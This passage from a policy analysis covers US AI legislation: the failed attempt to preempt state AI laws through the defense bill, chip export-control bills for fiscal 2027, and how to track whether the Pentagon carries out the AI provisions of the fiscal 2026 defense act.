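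Nobody outside the talks could say what the clause would do. Scalise had published neither its text nor an outline of its scope or length, as MacKenzie pointed out in *Last-Minute AI Law Preemption May Sneak into the NDAA*, a statement from Americans for Responsible Innovation. This hurt the attempt because members who might have accepted a three-year pause on a few kinds of law could not tell whether they were getting that or another ten-year moratorium, and opponents could campaign against the worst version.

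Opponents acted quickly. More than 290 state lawmakers signed a letter against the proposal, about 30 more than had joined the group's coalition against the summer moratorium. Faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers also sent letters, according to MacKenzie in *AI Law Preemption Dropped from NDAA*. The group had helped organize the summer campaign and had an interest in making the backlash look large. But Mike Rogers, the Republican whose view mattered most and again one of the four people negotiating the bill, said that preemption had lost its momentum and "doesn't have enough support".

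Trump's backing did change some positions. Sanders had said in June that Congress must not strip states of their right to regulate AI. When the Daily Signal, the conservative outlet that published Adams' article, asked about the new attempt, her office praised Trump's leadership on AI and did not repeat the objection.

Grande (2025), in *State AI Law Ban Cut From Defense Bill As Fight Continues*, reported that Scalise had conceded by December 3 that the clause on state AI laws was unlikely to be in the defense bill, though he said the proposal was still alive and could return elsewhere. The negotiators released their text without the clause on December 7.

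### The case for one national rule

A developer usually trains one model and offers it in every state. If California requires one kind of safety test, New York another and Texas a particular approach to political viewpoints, the developer must either meet all three requirements or build separate versions. In practice it will often follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere, so California legislators could end up setting policy for people in Ohio, who cannot vote for them. Large companies can afford lawyers for fifty sets of rules, but a startup with twenty employees may not be able to. If it can't, rules meant to restrain large companies would protect them from smaller competitors.

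Advocates of preemption add that AI now affects national security and competition with China, which the federal government normally handles. A single federal agency could also hire people who understand frontier models and get access to classified information about threats. Few state agencies can do either. Federal rules need not be weak, so someone who wants strict testing of dangerous models could reasonably prefer one demanding federal standard to a dozen state laws that define "frontier model" in different ways.

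### The case for state laws

Congress had no such standard to offer in 2025, so removing the state laws would have left many of the subjects they covered without a specific rule. The attorneys general listed the protections at risk, including laws against AI-generated explicit images and deepfakes meant to mislead voters, protections for tenants when landlords use algorithms to set rents, limits on spam calls, and a duty to tell consumers when they are dealing with an AI. Adams notes that Texas, a business-friendly state, had its own laws on AI and privacy.

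States can also act sooner and correct mistakes more easily. If one state's law on AI companions for children fails, other states can learn from it, while a mistaken federal ban on such laws applies everywhere until Congress repeals it. Ten years is also a long time in this field. A moratorium starting in July 2025 would have lasted until 2035, and models became far more capable in the first year and a half of that period.

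Another argument for keeping state laws is that they give AI companies a reason to accept federal rules instead. If Congress overrides state laws before passing federal rules, the companies can oppose every federal bill, and most AI bills fail even without much opposition.

States had gone further than Congress on AI risk. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the developers of the largest models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The fiscal 2026 act contains no such requirements. It orders the Pentagon to plan for artificial general intelligence, and with a broad preemption clause it could also have ended California's rules for the companies trying to build such systems.

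The argument for a national standard is strongest for rules about how companies develop models, because a developer can't easily train a different model for each state, but it is weak for rules about use. A landlord in Denver who sets rents with software has to follow Colorado's housing laws anyway, and including an AI rule in those laws puts little burden on a developer in San Francisco. Most of the attorneys general's examples are laws about use, and the ten-year moratorium treated them the same way as rules on development. But even a preemption clause limited to development would cover the state laws that matter most for catastrophic risk, so it would be a fair trade only if Congress replaced those laws with something at least as strong.

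### Senate passage and presidential support

GAIN had public text, sponsors from both parties and a place in the Senate's bill. That got it into the negotiations but gave the House no reason to accept it, and the Senate's negotiators were not going to delay the whole defense bill over chip orders. Banks needed more allies in the House, or at least a neutral White House, but had neither.

The president and the House's second-ranking Republican backed preemption. Together they can get the negotiators to consider almost any proposal, but they could not supply the votes. The final bill needed Democratic support in the Senate, and several Republicans had already fought the summer moratorium. For Rogers and his fellow negotiators, who had spent most of a year on pay, ships and aircraft, preemption was not worth losing even a modest number of votes.

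The two failures also show that the defense bill is as open to people who want fewer AI rules as to people who worry about AI risk, and it attracts both for the same reason. Eric Gastfriend of Americans for Responsible Innovation called Scalise's attempt "the worst kind of backroom politics". The complaint was fair, since there was no text to read. But his group had also asked Congress to put its own priorities into the defense bill, and it would be inconsistent to object to using the bill this way only when an opponent does it. The better objection is to adding provisions late without public text, whichever side benefits.

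### The executive order and the 2026 framework

The day after the negotiators released their text, Trump wrote that "there must be only One Rulebook" for AI and promised an executive order. He signed it on December 11, a week before he signed the defense act. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some broadband money, much as they would have under the summer moratorium. The order also called for the president's advisers to draft legislation for a national framework.

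That last request reflects how little an order can do alone. Under the Constitution, a federal law overrides a conflicting state law, but a president's instruction to his own departments does not. The Justice Department can argue in court that a state AI law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute, but the state can keep enforcing its law unless a judge agrees. The threat to broadband funding may influence states sooner, especially poor and rural ones, because they can lose money while the lawsuits are still going on.

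The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, has fought every federal preemption move since that December. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports its position that neither a president nor an agency can erase state AI laws. EPIC is right about the president, but its claim about agencies is a little too broad, because an agency can override state rules when Congress has given it the power to do so. Congress has passed no general AI law granting that power, so the distinction makes little practical difference for now.

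In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the draft framework mentioned earlier. It would preempt state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). It would also write existing federal AI programs into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Its sponsors seem to have learned from 2025. The draft is public and has a Democratic sponsor, its preemption would last less than a third as long as the moratorium, and it offers some federal policy in return. It would still preempt the state laws most relevant to frontier AI, and Roll Call reported a safety group's complaint that it does too little about the "dangers of advanced AI".

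The draft framework would extend the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which helps companies and the government exchange information about attacks, through fiscal 2035. Section 1706 of the House's fiscal 2027 defense bill would also extend the law, through 2035. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) asks negotiators to keep that section because the law expires in December 2026. Negotiators left a renewal out of the fiscal 2026 act. If they accept it this time, the framework will lose one of the least controversial reasons to vote for it.

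Preemption is not among the outside technology measures that leaders had reportedly cleared for the fiscal 2027 bill by December 4. They could still try to add it before releasing the text, as Scalise tried a year earlier.

### Chips return in stronger form

GAIN's supporters had a much better year. By July 2026, members of Congress were trying to put three chip-export measures into the fiscal 2027 bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) called this a new escalation in the technology rivalry between the US and China. In September, Senate Democrats including Chuck Schumer, Warren and Andy Kim used Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping to press the president on chip exports, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

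A scandal then weakened Nvidia, which had defeated GAIN. In November Jensen Huang resigned as its chief executive after reports of an affair with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer. American authorities suspected her of spying for China, which Beijing denies, and suspected Megaspeed of helping China obtain restricted chips. Jensen Huang returned after 11 days, with Trump's help. The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026) reported that lawmakers and advocates already thought new chip limits were more likely to pass. On November 12 House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a "developing consensus" for limiting China's access, according to *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), a Reuters story in The Korea Times.

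House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include three of the chip bills, but the package still needed the consent of one lawmaker, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. He gave it on December 3, shortly before opening a televised hearing with Huang. This was the first time he had signaled support for the chip bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico.

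| Bill | What it targets | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Sales of advanced chips, and remote use of them | Ban sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Smuggling | Have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad |
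| MATCH Act | Machines for making chips | Restrict sales and servicing of equipment from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan |

Banks is also behind the AI Overwatch Act, which goes much further than GAIN. Under GAIN, Nvidia could have sold China any chip that passed the security review once American orders were filled. The new bill would bar it from selling Blackwell-class chips there for 18 months, even if it had unsold stock in the United States. The stronger bill has come closer to passing, although weaker versions of a proposal usually have a better chance in the defense bill. Defending Nvidia became politically riskier over the year, while chip supply changed much less.

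The ban is easier to accept because Trump himself has repeatedly said that China should not be able to buy Blackwell chips or the newer Vera Rubin ones. But his administration allowed case-by-case sales of the H200, a chip one generation older, and the 30-day review would give Congress a say over such licenses. Nvidia has already stopped those sales and told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in the three months to October.

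Al-Eqtisadiah reported that negotiators changed the bills only slightly, and the changes it describes favor equipment makers. The MATCH Act would have forbidden companies such as ASML to service restricted machines already in China. They would now need American permission instead. The government would also have to negotiate with allies before imposing controls on their companies. Allies would have 150 days to bring their own rules into line, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. A complete ban on servicing would have hurt ASML, which expects about 20 percent of this year's revenue to come from China, and strained the Dutch government's relations with Beijing.

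A fourth proposal, the Remote Access Security Act, is not on the list of cleared bills. It would have let the Commerce Department stop Chinese firms from renting Nvidia chips in data centers outside China, which export rules on physical chips do not cover. The AI Overwatch Act has a similar aim and includes language on remote access that Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, supports. In November, the Commerce Department issued a rule that takes a first step toward keeping Chinese companies away from large clusters of chips for training advanced models. It also restricted seven Asian firms, according to Nash (2026), in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*. Members want a statute partly because a department can loosen such rules as quickly as it tightens them.

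At the hearing, Scott said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang testified that Nvidia chips sometimes end up in Chinese hands inside finished computers but that he had "great confidence" in his customers, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. He also said the most advanced chips should go to American companies first. Banks asked how that fit with Nvidia's campaign against GAIN, which had proposed roughly the same thing. Huang answered that he did not remember calling the bill harmful and did not know its details.

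The industry still has arguments against the new bills. Nvidia and other companies had warned that chip tracking was untested and might not be technically possible. Nvidia weakened that argument three days before the hearing, when it said it would require some cloud customers outside the United States to run its processor-tracking software. Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, had the whole chip industry in mind when he asked for a "clean" bill. A ban gives Chinese customers a strong reason to buy from Chinese chipmakers, and the lost revenue can't pay for research in California. Few senators of either party wanted to make that case for Nvidia in the week of the hearing.

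The three bills were close to passage on December 4. Leaders expected to release the defense package within days, and the White House often asks for last-minute changes at this stage. If the defense bill fails, Banks and his allies will have to start again in the new Congress in January.

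## How to tell whether an enacted provision has been carried out

Once a provision becomes law, Pentagon officials have to carry it out, and outsiders often cannot tell whether they have. By early December 2026, the first deadlines in the fiscal 2026 act for the Steering Committee, the model-assessment team and the contractor security framework had all passed. The Pentagon had apparently not publicly confirmed meeting any of them.

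Anyone can check a provision in four steps:

1. List each task in the section, with the official responsible, the deadline, the recipient and the date the duty expires.
2. See whether officials must publish the result or only send it to Congress.
3. Look for traces of the work in Pentagon announcements, testimony, letters from members, and audits by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress.
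4. Search later defense acts for the section, because Congress may have changed or repealed it.

Some deadlines depend on when an earlier step is completed. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) requires the Pentagon to brief the defense committees (armed services and appropriations, in both chambers) within 30 days of completing each stage of the assessment work, even if the stage is finished late. If the secretary set up the team on September 1, three months late, the briefing would be due on October 1. If he never set it up, no briefing would be due, and the committees would have to notice the missed step themselves.

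A search for the names used in the law could also miss relevant documents, because some of those names have changed. The Pentagon now calls itself the Department of War, and the federal government has adopted the term "super intelligence" in place of artificial intelligence, as Terrill (2026) reported in November in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. The office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer became the Super Intelligence Office, though the Pentagon says its mission is the same, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026). Section numbers repeat from year to year. For example, section 1532 bans DeepSeek in the fiscal 2026 act but is about high-performance computing in the fiscal 2025 act.

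### The fiscal 2026 act in December 2026

In this table, "unconfirmed" means that public sources do not settle whether officials did the work.

| Duty | Deadline | Who receives the result | Must it be public? | Known by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set up the Steering Committee (section 1535, ends December 31, 2027) | April 1, 2026 | Nobody | No | No public sign of it |
| Steering Committee's report | January 31, 2027 | Defense committees | Yes, the unclassified part | Not yet due |
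| Set up the assessment team (section 1533, team ends December 31, 2030) | June 1, 2026 | Defense committees, by briefing | No | Unconfirmed |
| Choose lead offices for different uses of AI | January 1, 2027 | The same | No | Not yet due |
| Finish the assessment framework | June 1, 2027 | The same | No | Not yet due |
| Assess all major AI systems | January 1, 2028 | The same | No | Not yet due |
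| Status update on the security framework (section 1513) | June 16, 2026 | Defense committees | No | Unconfirmed |
| The security framework itself | None | Contractors, through purchasing rules | Not specified | Apparently unfinished |

Basumallik and colleagues found no public material, as of June 30, showing that the Steering Committee existed or had met. Nothing that settles the question appears to have come out since. The Pentagon did not have to announce the committee, so the lack of public material does not prove that it violated the provision.

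By law, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, belongs to the Steering Committee and leads the assessment team. On May 14, six weeks after the committee's deadline, he submitted a long statement on military AI to a House armed services subcommittee. Stanley's *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) describes drone swarms, data centers on military land and work with several regional commands, but mentions neither body. Officials write such statements to promote their work, so he may have left out a planning committee that had little to show yet.

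The department does publicize other AI groups. A week after Stanley's statement, Collins (2026) reported that his office had formed a task force to put AI experts in operational units, and named the two captains in charge. The White House was similarly open about President Trump's Super Intelligence Force. In *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, Stan (2026) noted that the force has no statutory authority. It met for the first time in mid-October and set up a risk study, according to Reuters' *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026). Information about the Steering Committee is harder to find, even though the committee has a legal mandate.

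The report that U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) requires by January 31, 2027 will be the best test, but the section sets no date for publishing the unclassified part. If nothing is public in February, the report may only be awaiting release. If it still isn't public by summer, the Pentagon has probably failed to write it or is withholding it.

The security framework is supposed to extend the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification program to AI, but the Pentagon halted that program's next phase on July 13, four weeks after the status update was due. The phase was to begin on November 10. *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (Wakeman, 2026) reports that contractors will still assess their own cybersecurity, but the department will not require the outside certifications it had planned. According to SC Media's *Pentagon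 suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026), officials feared that the phase's cost would drive many companies out of defense work, and they gave a task force 60 days to recommend changes. In a July purchasing memo, *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), the Department of Defense told contracting officers to work on removing or revising the certification requirement.

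The suspension does not cancel section 1513. But if the AI rules follow the reduced program, a company could vouch for its own protection of model weights without an outside check. Elevate's *AI Framework for CMMC*, an undated guide written after the suspension, describes the AI framework as unfinished and without a deadline. Elevate sells help with compliance, so it has little reason to make the rules sound further away than they are.

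The certification program began with a provision in the fiscal 2020 act and, as Ferraro points out, took years to finalize. Its outside certifications were due to start almost seven years after Congress passed that act. At the same pace, equivalent checks on AI suppliers would start in late 2032.

Two other deadlines passed in August. A task force on "sandboxes", isolated computing environments where staff can try out AI safely, was due to brief the defense committees by August 1. Section 1512 required the Pentagon to send Congress a review of how it secures its own AI by August 31, according to *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner. It is unconfirmed whether the briefing or the review was delivered.

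### Duties from the two earlier acts

Older provisions have had more time to leave a record, but the reports likely to be most informative about AI risk are hard to trace. The fiscal 2025 act requires an annual report on lethal autonomous weapons through 2029. Basumallik and colleagues describe this requirement in detail but don't say whether the Pentagon has met it. It is also unclear what became of the fiscal 2024 study of weaknesses in military AI, which was due in December 2024. Either document could be classified, and people outside the government can't distinguish a classified report from one that was never written. Committee staff can, so asking a member's office may be more useful than searching further.

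Notices required only when a particular event occurs are even harder to verify. If the committees receive no notice of a waiver for an autonomous weapon, the Pentagon may have granted none, or may have granted one without telling them.

Clauses that withhold money are a good place to look for missed deadlines. One example, though not about AI, involves section 241 of the fiscal 2024 act, which required a Joint Energetics Transition Office to speed up work on explosives and propellants. Two years later the office still did not exist, so negotiators of the fiscal 2026 act limited travel money for the Pentagon's acquisition and research officials until the department set it up, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Joint Energetics Transition Office Delay Cited In Travel Funds Hold*. The delay is easy to document only because Congress wrote it into a later law.

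Congress may also change a duty before outsiders know whether officials met the original, so the original wording can be an outdated standard for judging compliance. In the fiscal 2025 act, passed in 2024, Congress ordered the Pentagon to produce a roadmap for high-performance computing. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress amended that section a year later to require that plans for data centers on military bases take energy needs into account.

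### How often the Pentagon reports on time

There seems to be no reliable figure for how often the Pentagon meets its reporting deadlines. Auditors found that the department kept little data on its performance. GAO's *Defense Management* (2022) does report the size of the workload, which grew from 513 new reporting requirements from Congress in fiscal 2000 to 1,429 in fiscal 2020.

The Pentagon office that handles relations with Congress reads each act and assigns the reports it requires. Officials said this could take three to six months, so for the fiscal 2026 act the office would finish between mid-March and mid-June. The status update on AI security was due on June 16, so the office might not have formally assigned it until the week it was due. In practice, many parts of the Pentagon read the act themselves and start sooner. They also argue about who should do the work, and one told GAO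 that it contests between a quarter and half of its assignments.

In 2022, GAO recommended that the Pentagon consult its own staff about reforms and measure its performance. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations. According to GAO, both were still open as of February 2026, and the Pentagon had not issued revised instructions for assigning reports.

The Pentagon usually has 30 days to comment on GAO's draft audits, and its average time rose by about 23 percent between December 2022 and November 2024, according to GAO (2025). Over six months in 2024, it was late with comments on 45 reports. GAO granted extensions for 38 of those, and the Pentagon met the new deadline for only 13. The Steering Committee's report may well be late too, since forecasting the path of AGI is much harder than commenting on a finished draft.

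AI may help the department submit reports on time. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, has said it could draft an annual report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, according to ChatAI's *The Pentagon Turns to AI to Draft Congressional Reports*. Another official described telling a short-staffed team to use the department's AI platform for a report that was due and "do the best you can". This could free people for harder work, but it also makes an on-time report weaker evidence that senior officials thought about the subject. Readers can check the Steering Committee's report against the law, which calls for measurable goals and estimates of the money, people and infrastructure that advanced AI will need. If the report leaves those out, the committee has avoided the decisions most likely to cause disagreement.

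### Why execution falls short

The simplest reason is a lack of resources. Without its own staff or budget, the Steering Committee will probably depend on subordinates who cannot make commitments for the Army or the budget office.

Vague terms make nominal compliance easy. Section 1533 calls for "governance structures" and for levels of assessment based on "ultimate use case-based risk", but defines neither. A one-page chart showing who approves what could count as a governance structure. Basumallik and colleagues accept that Congress had reason not to set technical thresholds in law, since they would soon be out of date, but think it could at least have listed what officials must consider.

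The deadlines also lag behind the technology and the Pentagon's use of it. The Maven Smart System, which helps commanders find and choose targets, has more than 50,000 users, according to Stanley's statement. Maven and a companion data platform helped American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in the first weeks of the Iran war. Maven appears to meet the law's definition of a major AI system, so the Pentagon will have to assess it under the new framework, but not until January 1, 2028, some 22 months after the war began. The department may have tested Maven thoroughly under other rules. If it did not, the section 1533 assessment will reveal any weakness long after commanders came to rely on the system.

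Trump's June memorandum widened the gap by ordering new purchasing procedures by about October 3, 2026, eight months before the assessment framework's deadline. Basumallik and colleagues could not tell whether anyone would coordinate the two. If nobody does, the team will have to fit its tests into a purchasing system designed without them.

Hegseth's AI strategy is the clearest case of executive policy in tension with a statute. The department issued his memo on January 9, 2026, three weeks after the defense act became law. It was one of three issued that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). The memo gives the AI office seven "pace-setting projects", including the platform that offers commercial models to the whole department. Each project has its own leader, and the text published by the Department of War (2026) requires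 monthly demonstrations of progress to the deputy secretary and Michael.

The deputy secretary also co-chairs the Steering Committee, which only has to meet every three months. An official who must show him results on one task every month but can leave the other until next winter will naturally work on the first. Andrew Mapes of the AI office told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that his colleagues had refocused on carrying out Hegseth's strategy and the national AI action plan.

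The memo also requires the newest commercial models to reach the department's users within about 30 days of release. Courtney, a Navy officer, calls this requirement "AI Model Parity" in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* and points out that program managers must meet it alongside the act's binding duties on security and assessment. If a test takes longer than a month, they will have to choose between meeting the deadline and completing the test.

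Hegseth has described barriers to testing and contracting as "operational risks", according to Air University, and created a team in Michael's office that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The team cannot waive section 1533's order to write an assessment framework, but it could probably waive much of what the framework contains, because those rules would be department policy. If the framework required six weeks of testing before a new model could help to choose targets, for example, the team could treat that period as a barrier and shorten it. The Pentagon would arguably still have carried out the order to write a framework. A sponsor can protect a particular test from these waivers by writing it into the statute.

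The department's structure favors speed too. It moved the AI office under Michael, and the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* reports some analysts' concern that this could mean less focus on AI. Mapes thinks the move shows that AI is a priority. They could both be partly right if the department is prioritizing adoption and giving assessment less attention. In January, Hegseth also replaced three overlapping innovation oversight groups with a single one under Michael, Breaking Defense reported. Leaders who are cutting committees to save time are unlikely to put much effort into one that Congress required.

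### What Congress can do about it

The cheapest tool is a letter. On March 3, 2026, Senator Jim Banks, the Indiana Republican behind GAIN, wrote to Hegseth about the Steering Committee and asked for a staff briefing within 60 days, or by May 2. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026) has the full text. He suggested six subjects, among them:

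- how well the United States can predict what China's best models will be able to do before their release
- whether AI that does AI research could improve so fast that one country gains a lasting lead
- how China might sabotage American AI development
- how to detect AI projects hidden in secret data centers

These are serious questions about advanced AI, and few members of Congress have put them to the Pentagon in such detail. But all six subjects concern China. Banks did not ask how commanders would override an AI system or what limits the committee would propose on using one, though the committee's job covers both. If the committee receives no other letter, it has a reason to concentrate on rivals and treat the risks of the Pentagon's own systems more briefly.

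A letter also has no legal force, and it is not publicly known whether Banks got his briefing. Basumallik and colleagues still think sustained interest from even one or a few members could improve the committee's chances. They see the best opportunity for this in 2027, because the committee continues for 11 months after its report is due and has nothing more to deliver. Members could use hearings in those months to ask which recommendations the Pentagon has adopted.

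Withholding travel money puts more pressure on officials, but the results so far are mixed. Raw Story's *Hegseth to face punishment under Defense bill* reported that the fiscal 2026 act let Hegseth spend only 75 percent of his travel budget until he gave the armed services committees unedited video of strikes on suspected drug boats. The conditions also included overdue quarterly reports and a report on lessons from the war in Ukraine, according to Deseret News (2025).

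Six months later, the Senate committee's fiscal 2027 draft proposed a limit of 25 percent. According to Defense News' *Senate eyes Hegseth travel cuts without probes into Iran school bombing*, its list of missing items again included the boat videos, as well as an investigation into the bombing of a girls' school in Iran. The first penalty had evidently not produced everything Congress wanted. None of the conditions in these accounts concerns AI. Members seem to reserve the threat for matters that already make headlines, unlike a late framework for testing AI models.

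Congress can also ask GAO to audit a program, which gives members evidence from inside the department that they rarely get by writing a letter. But an audit takes time, and the Pentagon can agree with the findings and then do little, as it has with the two recommendations on reporting. The watchdog group POGO urged Congress to use the fiscal 2027 act to address GAO recommendations that agencies have left open for years.

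Congress can use the next year's bill to repair a weak provision. Basumallik and colleagues suggest using section 1533's briefing system in other AI provisions, including the one on the Steering Committee, while keeping the burden on staff in mind. Those briefings would work better with fixed dates, because the Pentagon would then have to explain any steps it had missed as well as report its progress.

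Section 1535 does not assign anyone to keep the Steering Committee's policy up to date once the committee expires. A House amendment from June 2026 would give the Pentagon's AI office a lasting duty to prepare the department for AGI "and other forms of highly advanced artificial intelligence" (House Rules Committee, 2026). It is unclear whether the House adopted the amendment.
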